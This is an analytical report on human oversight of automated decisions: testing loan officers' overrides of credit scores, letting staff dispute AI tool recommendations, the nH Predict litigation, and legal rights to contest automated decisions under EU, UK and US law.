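| L1 or L2 | 700 | 126 | 70 (10%) | $98,000 profit |
| L3 or X | 800 | 144 | 155 (19%) | $233,000 loss |
| All | 1,500 | 270 | 225 (15%) | $135,000 loss |

The managers did much better than the score when they relied on documents about income or payments, but no better, and perhaps slightly worse, when they relied on an explanation. If the lender had allowed only overrides based on such documents, it would have earned $98,000.

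That profit does not subtract the cost of the managers' time. Reading a file costs $15, and managers read five files for each approval, so the reading for the 700 overrides cost $52,500. If managers still read all 7,500 files and approved only 700, the reading would cost $112,500 and use up the whole profit. A narrower rule is profitable only if somebody first checks which applicants have sent the documents.

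The narrower rule would also have turned away 645 people who repaid. The lender may decide that it can't afford to lend to them, but the board should see that number beside the $233,000.

Before it changes the rule, the lender should check the prediction of 18%. The score's forecasts below the cut-off are based on little evidence, because the lender has lent to few people there. It can compare predicted and actual defaults just above the review band, where managers rarely step in. If the score predicted 9% there and only 7.5% defaulted, it overstated risk by a fifth. The same error below the cut-off would explain the whole difference between 18% and 15%. The managers as a group would then have shown no skill, though the contrast between the two rows of reasons would remain.

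The lender should also check that the pattern holds in the next year's loans, because anyone who sorts 1,500 loans in enough ways will find a group that did well by luck. The most common US credit bureau scores predict serious arrears over the following 24 months, according to the FDIC. A lender that uses the same period won't know how this year's overrides turned out until two years after the year's last loan.

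Overrides can also mislead the people who maintain the score. The FDIC warns that managers' judgement can seriously compromise later checks on a model. If developers mix the 1,500 hand-picked borrowers with everyone else, they may overestimate how safe people with low scores are and lower the cut-off. The lender should mark these loans so that developers can analyse them separately.

### The declines nobody can see

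The same test doesn't work for the 1,400 high-side overrides, because the lender never lent to these applicants. If a manager declines a hundred reliable people, none of those mistakes shows up in her record as a bad loan. Researchers face the same problem. For example, De-Arteaga and colleagues had investigators' findings only for the calls that staff had chosen to investigate.

Model developers usually make assumptions about applicants who were declined. In what the FDIC calls "reject inferencing", they estimate how these applicants would have behaved and add the estimates to the data. The FDIC considers lending to such applicants just to improve a model too expensive and potentially harmful.

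The test needn't be expensive if the lender keeps it small. After managers have recorded their declines, the lender could draw 100 of the 1,400 at random and approve them for at most $2,500 each. The draw has to come afterwards because managers may decide differently if they know that someone will check. A $2,500 loan earns or loses a quarter of what an average loan does. If managers are right and 20% of these people default, the lender loses about $8,000 on the test. If managers are wrong and only 8% default, as the score might have predicted, it makes about $5,800.

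Knowing how many of the declined applicants would have defaulted is worth far more than that. At ordinary loan sizes, declining 1,400 people saves the lender $448,000 a year if 20% of them would have defaulted, but costs it $325,000 a year if 8% would have. A sample of 100 loans is enough to distinguish a 20% default rate from an 8% rate, but not 14% from 12%.

The lender should exclude applicants who plainly can't afford the repayments or whose documents look forged, because lending to them would be wrong and in many places illegal. The test therefore covers only the doubtful declines, which are probably the ones most worth checking. A default would still damage the borrower's credit record, so the lender should keep the sample small and stop early if the loans go badly. People may also repay $2,500 more easily than the $10,000 they asked for, in which case the test would make the managers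 look worse than they are.

Costello and colleagues' slider suggests a gentler version. The suppliers in their study mostly adjusted the amount of credit rather than refusing it, so the researchers could still see who paid. If the invented lender let a doubtful manager cut a loan to $2,500 instead of declining it, the lender would learn something from each case.

A lender can also let the score alone decide a random sample of files and compare the results with those of files that managers have read. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar comparison at a large European savings bank, between investment advice produced by AI alone and advice produced with a person involved.

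The cheapest method is to compare strict managers with lenient ones, but it needs a lot of data. Suppose ten managers each get a random 7,000 of the applicants who pass the cut-off, and a lenient one declines 70 while a strict one declines 210. The lenient manager's 140 extra approvals should lead to extra defaults, but only about 18 at the break-even rate. If 5% of ordinary borrowers default, chance alone makes the two managers' totals differ by about 25, so the lender would need several years of data or many more managers to detect the effect. The comparison can also give the wrong answer if the two managers notice different things, because it assumes that the strict one would decline everyone the lenient one would, plus some more.

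### What an override rate can show

A board that sees only the override rate can't tell which of these situations it is in. A very low rate can come from a good score and sensible rules, or from managers who have stopped reading the files. If the invented lender kept only the L1 and L2 overrides, its low-side rate would fall from 5.0% to 2.3% and its results would improve by $233,000. To find out whether managers are still paying attention, the lender has to give them files with known errors.

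A very high override rate shows that people and the model often disagree, but not who is right. The Joint Research Centre's participants often overrode the AI and earned no more than people without one. Allegheny County staff also overrode the label often, and they caught some errors by doing so.

A difference in override rates between managers is more informative, if managers get their files at random. If one manager approves 7% of the applicants below the cut-off and another approves 3%, the gap is unfair to applicants, whichever manager has better judgement.

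Default rates won't quickly show which of them does. A manager with 210 low-side overrides and a true default rate of 15% could easily record anything from 10% to 20% in one year. Even after three years at that pace, the range would be about 12% to 18%, which still includes the break-even rate. The lender therefore still has to judge a single manager by reviewing her files, although it can judge its rules by their results.

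## Letting staff dispute AI recommendations and decisions about themselves

The invented lender's managers override scores as part of their job, but its call-centre advisers can't override the AI tool that advises them during calls. The lender expects them to follow it, and if they disagree they can only fill in a form. The lender may also use AI to make decisions about the advisers themselves, for example to rate their calls, plan their shifts or pick out people to discipline.

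If an adviser thinks the tool is about to harm a customer, she needs a fast answer, and her manager probably has no reason to resent the question. But if a system has rated her as too slow, she needs to know what it measured and to reach someone who can change the result, who may be the same manager who wants to get rid of her.

### Disagreeing with a recommendation

Suppose the invented lender has 40 advisers who each take 60 calls a day, and they think the tool is wrong on 2% of those 2,400 calls, or 48 calls. Filling in the ten-minute form for every disagreement would take them a combined eight hours a day. Using an on-screen button that takes 20 seconds would reduce that to 16 minutes.

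Pressing the button should save the recommendation, the facts on the screen and the version of the tool. The adviser picks a reason and enters what she would do instead. She has to do this at the time, because after a case goes wrong, people tend to remember doubts they didn't have.

The lender should then hold the action if a delay does no harm. For example, the tool might advise refusing a payment holiday on an instalment due in two weeks. The customer loses nothing by waiting until tomorrow, so the system should block the refusal and the adviser should tell the customer when to expect a decision.

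Each dispute has to go to a named person with a deadline. At the invented lender, this could be a hardship specialist from outside the adviser's team, who has four working hours to decide. If the specialist doesn't answer in time, the adviser's choice should stand, provided the lender's policy allows it. Without this rule, the specialist could defeat any dispute by ignoring it.

At ten minutes each, 48 disputes would fill the specialist's day, but many will have the same cause. If 30 of them arise because the tool counts a one-off bonus as regular income, one investigation settles all 30, and the other 18 take three hours.

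The adviser should hear the result and the reason by the end of the next day, because people who never hear back will stop pressing the button. If she was right, the tool's owner has to correct the tool, and the lender has to find the other customers who got the same advice. If she was wrong, the explanation may give her a fact she didn't have.

### When a case can't wait

Some customers can't wait four hours. Suppose a man tells the adviser that he has stopped buying insulin to keep up his payments, and the next $300 leaves his account tonight. The tool recommends against a payment holiday. The adviser should be able to suspend tonight's payment on her own authority and report it afterwards, because going without insulin could do him lasting harm and the lender can still collect the money next month.

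As a general rule, when delay is dangerous, the person handling the case decides, and she chooses the option that is easier to reverse. If neither option is reversible, the most senior qualified person she can reach in time decides. If nobody answers, she decides herself. Stop-work authority on oil rigs follows the same logic, although the adviser's decision affects only one customer.

Front-line staff hear many accounts of hardship, and some are untrue. The lender can limit the damage by capping each suspension at one instalment and having the specialist review every suspension the next day. If every adviser wrongly suspended one $300 payment a week, $12,000 a week would be delayed, but the lender would still receive most of it.

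### The nH Predict dispute

A right to disagree is of little use to employees who can meet their targets only by agreeing. Critics of UnitedHealth, a US health insurer, say its subsidiary naviHealth put staff in that position with a tool called nH Predict. The tool estimates how many days of rehabilitation a patient should need by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the insurer. The article reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the prediction, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

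Suppose a care coordinator handles 100 patients and the tool predicts 20 days for each, or 2,000 days in all. If the target applied to the total, she could add only 20 days. If she thought five patients each needed another week, she would have to add 35 days, and she could stay within the target only by taking 15 days away from other patients. The target would limit her even though no one had forbidden her to disagree with the tool about any individual patient.

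The company denies that the tool makes decisions. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, told Becker's that the tool is "used as a guide" to inform care providers and families about the help a patient may need. Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* also reports the company's position that it bases coverage decisions on the terms of each plan and the criteria of Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people. Both accounts could be partly true, because a doctor may sign every refusal while the coordinators who prepare the cases work to a numerical target.

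The families of two patients who had died sued the patients' insurer in 2023. One patient was Gene Lokken, aged 91, whose insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation after he broke his leg and ankle. His family then paid for nearly a year of care. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but let the families argue that the insurer had broken its contract. The insurer had promised in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims, and the families say that it used AI instead.

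To find out who really decided, the families asked for records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its staff. A magistrate judge's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, March 2026) requires the company to hand over those records, going back to November 2017, for the coordinators and medical directors who recommend care. The company must also produce what its internal AI Review Board wrote about the tool, but not the source code. This is a sensible division, because bonus terms might show whether a coordinator felt free to depart from the tool's prediction, which source code can't do.

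The magistrate judge also cited a US Senate report finding that the insurer's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase doesn't show that the tool made the decisions or that the refusals were wrong. The complaint alleges that the insurer reversed about 90% of the refusals that patients appealed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all refusals could be much lower than 90%.

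No court has yet ruled on whether the tool decided coverage. Under the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the families have until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of all affected patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether the company could add a new defence, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

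The invented lender could make the same mistake with a much milder target. If it asked advisers to follow the tool on 99% of calls, those who disagreed on 2% would miss the target even if they were right every time. The lender can measure how often advisers follow the tool, since a sudden change may reveal a fault, but it shouldn't base pay, ranking or discipline on the figure. It should also exclude time spent on disputes from the six-minute call target.

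### A professional's right to override

Nurses and doctors want more than a procedure for disagreeing. At a US Senate hearing reported by MeriTalk, a technology news site, Senator Ed Markey described nurses who cannot override clinical software without permission. In October 2025 he and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* (2025), which would protect health professionals who use their own judgement to override AI. The bill went to a committee the same day and, judging by LegiScan's *US SB2997* (2025), hasn't moved since.

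The bill would also require a committee on AI that includes non-managers and union representatives, and it would restrict the sharing of override data that identify a clinician, according to the *S. 2997 (119th) Bill Overview* on PolicySoup, a bill-summary site. The data restriction is useful because a hospital needs to know which recommendations its nurses reject, but ranking nurses by how often they reject them would discourage them from doing so.

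A California bill, AB 2575, would bar retaliation against health workers and let them complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. It would also stop a company whose AI harmed a patient from arguing in its defence that a health worker had failed to override the output. LegiList's *AB 2575* (2026) lists the bill as in committee, with a date of 19 March 2026. A related measure, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

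The rule on blame matters because an employer can use the right to override against the staff who hold it. If a nurse can reject a recommendation, her employer can blame her for any harm caused by accepting it, even if she had forty patients' alerts on the screen and ten seconds for each. A company that grants the right should therefore promise not to use it this way.

Hospitals have reasonable objections to an unlimited right to override AI recommendations. As with loans, the result could depend on who is on shift, and people sometimes overrule good advice. A nurse who has seen many false alarms about drug interactions may dismiss a real one. It makes sense to require a second professional to agree to a short list of overrides that could kill a patient, if a colleague is available in time. If every override needed a supervisor's permission, the nurse could only request one.

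The invented lender's advisers aren't licensed professionals, but it could put a similar promise in their contracts:

*An employee who disputes or departs from an AI recommendation in good faith will not lose pay, shifts, rating or employment because of it, even if she was wrong. Failing to override a recommendation is misconduct only if she knew it was wrong and had the authority, time and means to correct it.*

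### When the system judges the employee

Suppose the invented lender's software recommends dismissing any adviser whose calls average more than six minutes for three months. Two advisers, a woman and a man, work at the same speed, each taking 12 minutes for calls from people in hardship and five minutes for other calls. But hardship calls make up 30% of her calls and only 5% of his. Her average is 7.1 minutes and his is 5.4, so the software recommends dismissing only her. To defend herself, she has to learn what the software measured and reach someone who can consider the types of calls she took.

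The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, gives some workers both. It covers companies that use automated systems to organise people's work through an app or website, such as food delivery and ride-hailing firms. Its rules on algorithms protect self-employed workers as well as employees. The invented lender isn't this kind of company, so the directive wouldn't protect its advisers, but the lender could copy the rules.

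Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated decisions, and those staff must have the training and authority to override those decisions. They must also be protected from dismissal, discipline and other bad treatment for doing that job, which may matter more than authority to a reviewer whose manager bought the system. The EU's AI Act requires overseers to have authority and support but doesn't include this protection.

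Under Article 11, the worker can demand an oral or written explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and can speak to a contact person who has the authority to clarify it. If the platform suspends her account or refuses to pay her, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. She can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a reasoned written reply.

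These rights have gaps. Article 11 doesn't require the platform to have a different person do the review. The platform has to correct a decision only if it infringes the worker's rights, so a decision that is merely foolish can stand. The deadline for correction may also pass before the worker gets a reply. The platform must correct an infringement within two weeks of "the adoption of the decision", which seems to mean the original decision. A courier who asks for a review on day 10 could get the reply on day 24, ten days after the correction deadline. National laws should count the two weeks from the worker's request.

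Most countries don't have such laws yet. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian news report citing a count by EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into law. In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) had listed only Estonia, Italy and Slovakia, and named Germany among eight countries that hadn't published a draft.

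A directive binds governments, and a worker generally can't enforce it against a private company until national law includes it. In the meantime, workers can rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as drivers for Uber and Ola did in the Dutch courts. Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, sees a serious risk that Czechia will use the directive to reduce protection in other areas of employment law, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). But Article 26 forbids governments to use the directive as grounds for lowering the protection that platform workers already have.

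Germany's Works Constitution Act already gives employees a collective power that the directive doesn't. Employees have this power only if they have elected a works council. Their employer then needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance, and a conciliation board decides if the two sides can't agree. The council can therefore insist on a procedure for disputing assessments before the employer starts using the software. The directive only requires platforms to inform and consult workers' representatives and, if they have more than 250 workers in a country, to pay reasonable expenses for the representatives' expert.

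### California's law on dismissals

California has taken a narrower approach. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 (the No Robo Bosses Act), which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the result. Employers may not use the result for that decision if they can't corroborate it or if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

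The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. If the reviewer checks the file and finds that she was on legally protected leave, the employer can't dismiss her based on that output.

The slow adviser might do less well, because the law lets the reviewer confirm a result using the same data that produced it. Her average is 7.1 minutes, so a reviewer who checks the call log will find the software's figure correct. He would have to look beyond the log and compare types of call, which the law allows but doesn't require. A company that writes its own rule should require the reviewer to look at something the system didn't use and ask the employee for her account before deciding.

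Under SB 947, a worker learns that an automated system was used only when she is told she has lost her job. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the result. She can ask for a description of her own data, but the law gives her no right to a second review. An employer could avoid the notice by claiming that it relied on the software only a little. The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the law doesn't define "primarily relies" and predicts litigation over the term. In a legal case, however, once the other side has shown that the employer used such a system, the employer has to prove that it relied on it only a little.

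The penalty is $500 per violation, which is less than the invented lender earns on one good loan. Courts can add punitive damages and legal fees in cases brought by the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor. Employees can't sue under the law themselves. Earlier drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) would have let them sue and given them a copy of 12 months of their data.

Employers' objections help explain why the law is so narrow. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in October 2025, complaining that it required notices from businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). Business groups opposed that bill because of the growing burden of complying with California's AI rules (Mondaq, *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers To Provide Notice*). The vetoed bill would have covered hiring,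 promotion and work assignments, protected contractors as well as employees, and in most cases required a notice before the employer used the system. The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* compares that bill with the law.

The objection to notices is partly right, because staff who get one for every scheduling tool will stop reading them. It is a weaker argument for leaving out decisions about shifts and pay. An employer can push someone out by cutting her hours again and again until she resigns, and SB 947 doesn't cover decisions about hours.

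### Protection from reprisal

Employees who object need protection, and the usual forms cover different risks.

| Protection | What it does | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-retaliation clause | Forbids punishment for using a particular right | The manager can give another reason |
| Burden of proof on the employer | Makes the employer prove that it had another reason | The employee first has to show facts that point to reprisal |
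| Anonymous channel | Hides who complained | The details may identify the person anyway |
| Whistleblower law | Protects reports of lawbreaking, and under some laws of danger | An honest disagreement may be neither |

SB 947 and the Platform Work Directive both have anti-retaliation clauses, and Article 23 of the directive also shifts the burden of proof in some cases. A worker who believes a platform dismissed her for using her rights can demand the reasons in writing. If she then shows a court facts that suggest a reprisal, the platform has to prove it acted for another reason. This helps workers because the company usually holds the evidence of a manager's motive. But the rule on proof covers only dismissal and its equivalents, so it does not help a worker whose manager punishes her with bad shifts.

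Anonymous channels work better for reporting patterns than for disputing single cases. If one of the invented lender's 40 advisers anonymously disputes the advice on a call at 3:10 on Tuesday, the lender can identify her from the phone log. She could safely report that team leaders are telling people not to press the button, because any of the 40 might have written that. Anonymity also makes it harder for the lender to ask her questions or tell her the result, so it should use a system that lets them exchange messages without revealing her name.

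Whistleblower law is the protection people are most likely to overestimate. If the tool tells advisers to demand money from customers who owe nothing, an adviser who reports it is probably reporting a breach of law. But if she thinks a lawful repayment plan is too harsh for a particular customer, she is disagreeing with a business judgement, and the law may not protect her. She would need to know which kind of complaint she had before making it, and few advisers could tell. Some whistleblower laws also cover only certain employers. According to *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed Or Vetoed in 2025* (Mithani, 2025), California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects whistleblowers at large AI developers, and a consumer lender isn't one.

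The company's own rules therefore have to cover honest disagreement, as the invented lender's contract clause does. The lender should also check whether it keeps that promise. Suppose ten of the 40 advisers raise most of the disputes, and over a year the lender disciplines five advisers, four of them from that group of ten. If discipline were unrelated to raising disputes, at least four of the five would come from that group only about 1% of the time. This doesn't prove reprisal, because the ten may differ from their colleagues in other ways, but someone outside the call centre should read the four files.

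Some advisers who expect to be dismissed for poor work will probably start disputing recommendations to protect themselves. The lender can still dismiss them if it can show that it recorded concerns about their work before their first dispute, or that it also dismisses advisers who do similarly poor work but never dispute anything. A manager who can show neither should delay the dismissal until he can show one of them.

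## Finding out which decisions customers may contest by law

An adviser who disputes a recommendation depends mostly on her employer's rules, while a customer often has a legal right to contest a decision. The customer's rights vary with where she lives, what the company decided and whether a person had any influence on the result. The hypothetical lender therefore doesn't have the same legal duties to all of the 29,900 applicants it turns down each year.

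### Five questions in order

The lender can work out what it owes a customer by asking five questions.

1. Where does the customer live? EU and UK law give people rights over many kinds of automated decision, while US federal law has specific rules for credit. A US company that offers loans to people in the EU still has to follow the GDPR.
2. What did the company decide? A refused loan comes with extra duties in both the EU and the US.
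3. How much did a person influence the result? If someone examined the case and could have changed the result, the GDPR's special rules on automated decisions fall away. Other rules may still apply.
4. How serious is the effect? Refusing a loan is serious, but sending a payment reminder at nine instead of noon is not.
5. What does the company therefore owe? The answer may be notice, reasons, correction of wrong data, human review or nothing.

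The mistake staff are most likely to make is stopping at the third question. Having a manager's name on the file may take a decision outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, but an EU borrower can still demand a review under consumer credit law.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions that a company makes by machine alone. Under the EU Court of Justice's ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), this right applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

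The court reads the article as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if no customer complains. A company may automate the decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the customer, EU or national law authorises it, or the customer has given explicit consent.

Even then, a company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, state her point of view and contest the decision. If the company relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards, and the court says these must include the same three rights. The preamble also mentions an explanation of the decision, but a preamble only helps judges interpret the articles and creates no right by itself.

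At the invented lender, 30,000 applications score below the cut-off. Managers read about 7,500 of these and approve 1,500. The lender refuses the other 22,500 without anyone opening the file, so Article 22 covers those refusals. It probably doesn't cover the 6,000 refusals that a manager confirmed after reading the application, or the 1,400 applications that a manager declined after they passed the cut-off.

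### When the score is itself the decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and wouldn't tell her which facts it had used or how much each one counted. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

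If the CJEU had accepted that argument, OQ would have had no one to explain the refusal to her. SCHUFA would have owed her no explanation because it would not have counted as the decision-maker, and the lender couldn't have given one because lenders generally don't know how an agency produces a score. The CJEU therefore held that producing a score is a decision under Article 22 when the score plays a determining role in whether someone gets credit. SCHUFA then needs one of the three exceptions. The German court that referred the case doubted that national law provided one, because that law regulated how companies use scores but not how agencies create them.

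The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the ruling depends on this finding of fact. The ruling leaves open how often a lender has to follow a score before the score counts as the decision.

The invented lender refuses 28,500 of the 30,000 applicants below its cut-off, or 95%. If it bought its scores from an agency, the agency would have trouble arguing that it only supplied information. The lender makes its own scores, so it is responsible for both the score and the refusal, but the case still matters to its managers, who change the result in 20% of the low-scoring files they read. That is decent evidence that they influence the outcome. If they changed only 20 files out of 7,500, a court could easily conclude that the score had decided all of them.

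### How to explain the logic

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated their credit too weak. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to supply "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court responsible for enforcing this finding asked what the company should do in practice.

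According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the ruling, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of their personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could make sense of it. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

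The invented lender might write to an applicant who scored 631:

*We compared your payment record, your debts and your time with your employer with those of past borrowers. You scored 631 and needed 640. We counted a $4,000 loan as still open. Without that loan, and with everything else the same, you would have scored 655.*

She learns from the first two sentences only that she narrowly missed, but the last two give her something to check. If she repaid that loan two years ago, she now knows why the lender turned her down. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one debt may depend on her income and everything else in the file, but the lender can still work it out by running the model again without the loan. The lender should pick facts she can check or change, because she can't act on being told that a longer credit history would have helped.

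Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. When they do, the CJEU requires them to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides by weighing the customer's interest against the company's. A country's law also may not deny access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake.

Customers have to ask for the explanation to use this right, and the company generally has a month to reply. The €10 contract suggests that a lender shouldn't refuse to explain a decision because the sum is small.

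### Whether Article 22 will change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the article would set out when companies may make automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to this move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), written in March, EDRi welcomed a first compromise among governments that removed several of the changes it feared most, but still wanted the EU to reject the whole package.

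Whether a lender can use the exception for contracts depends largely on what "necessary" means. The invented lender's managers would need about 33,000 hours a year to read all 100,000 applications at twenty minutes each, so the lender would call automation necessary. A declined applicant could reply that hiring twenty managers is expensive but possible.

In May, the Council of the EU (2026), which represents national governments, prepared a draft that would settle this in the lender's favour. The draft kept the wording about a right, but said that a company may automate a decision even if a person could have made it. It also said that if several automated methods work equally well, the company should choose the least intrusive one. That passage concerns whether a company may automate a decision, and it would not take away the customer's right to contest the result.

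Governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). It could differ from the May draft, so lenders shouldn't rely on the draft's wording. The European Parliament still needed its own position before negotiations could begin, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a joint text from two of the Parliament's committees that largely keeps the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions. The existing rules remain in force until the two sides agree on a law, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm NautaDutilh. A lender that treats the proposal as law before then could be breaking the current article each time it automatically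 refuses an application.

### The wider right for borrowers

EU borrowers have a second right that doesn't depend on Article 22. It comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), known as the Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules have applied since 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) of the directive covers any creditworthiness assessment that "involves the use of automated processing of personal data", even if a person made the final decision.

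At the invented lender, the model scored 7,400 of the declined applicants before a manager looked at them, so this also covers their refusals, which Article 22 probably misses. All 29,900 declined applicants would be covered if they lived in the EU.

The right to "human intervention" in the directive has three parts. The borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also state her own point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the loan decision.

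The last part matters because a lender could otherwise correct the assessment without reopening the decision. If a clerk removes the repaid loan and only files the new score of 655, her application is still refused. The directive also lets the applicant ask for a new decision.

Under Article 18(9), a lender that rejects an application must tell the borrower without delay and, where relevant, refer her to debt advice. If the lender used automated processing, it must also tell her so and explain her right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision.

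Article 18(6) lets a lender provide credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet her obligations, so a reviewer can't approve a loan out of sympathy and instead needs better facts. The directive requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information on income, expenses and other financial circumstances. Lenders may not rely exclusively on credit history, so the law encourages reviewers to look at facts such as an applicant's rent payments.

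Article 18 sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require a different person to carry it out. Like the Platform Work Directive, it binds governments rather than companies, so a borrower relies on her country's law implementing it. The lender has to check each country's law for deadlines, procedure and the authority that hears complaints. If a country is late in passing that law, its borrowers can still use Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies directly, but only against fully automated refusals.

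### Two narrower EU rights

Directive (EU) 2023/2673, on financial services sold at a distance, has applied since 19 June 2026. If a company deals with customers through online tools such as chatbots, they can ask to talk to a person before signing and, in justified cases, afterwards. This helps a customer who can't get a chatbot to explain an interest rate, but it doesn't entitle her to have a refusal reviewed. Where the directive conflicts with the consumer credit rules, those rules prevail.

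Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a company bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The company must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The Act's high-risk list includes credit scoring but not systems for detecting financial fraud.

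Article 86's starting date is open to argument. Under the Act's original timetable, the article began to apply on 2 August 2026. *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, from the Society for Computers & Law, reports that the EU adopted the AI part of the Omnibus on 29 June. That part moved the duties for high-risk credit scoring to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the delay appears to cover the classification rules too. A lender could therefore argue that nobody can use the article until December 2027.

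The argument hardly matters for a declined borrower, because Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides a right to an explanation, as the Consumer Credit Directive does.

### The UK after its 2025 Act

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then loosened it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since the Act's rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, companies may generally make significant decisions by machine without meeting one of the old exceptions. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, remain tightly restricted.

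In return, the company must give the customer information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A UK lender no longer has to argue that automation is "necessary", but the customers it declines can ask for much the same things as before.

The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. A British loan applicant whose file a manager read properly therefore has no right to a second review under these rules, a limit that the EU has removed for borrowers. She can still have wrong data corrected and complain to the lender or the Financial Ombudsman Service.

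### Reasons without review in the US

US federal law takes nearly the opposite approach. Under Regulation B, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The duty is the same whether the decision came from a model or a manager, but she has no general right to have a person review it.

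A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers errors in credit reports. If the lender used a report, it must name the credit bureau and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. The bureau generally has 30 days to investigate. Even if the bureau corrects the report, the lender doesn't have to reopen the application, so she has to apply again.

On paper, California comes closer to the European model. From 1 January 2027, state regulations require companies to let people opt out of automated technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions, including lending. A company need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to someone with the authority to change the result. But California's privacy law exempts personal data subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a financial privacy law. The exemption covers most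 of what a consumer lender learns from an application, so the invented lender's Californian customers may gain very little.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have given people reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026 and then debated a narrower replacement. A lender should check which version is in force before it promises Colorado customers any rights.

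These are the results for four of the invented lender's decisions. In all four, EU and UK customers can also have wrong personal data corrected.

| Decision | EU customer | UK customer | US customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model declines an application and nobody reads it | Explanation and human review | Information and human intervention | Specific reasons |
| A manager declines someone who met the cut-off | Explanation and human review, under consumer credit law | Nothing more | Specific reasons |
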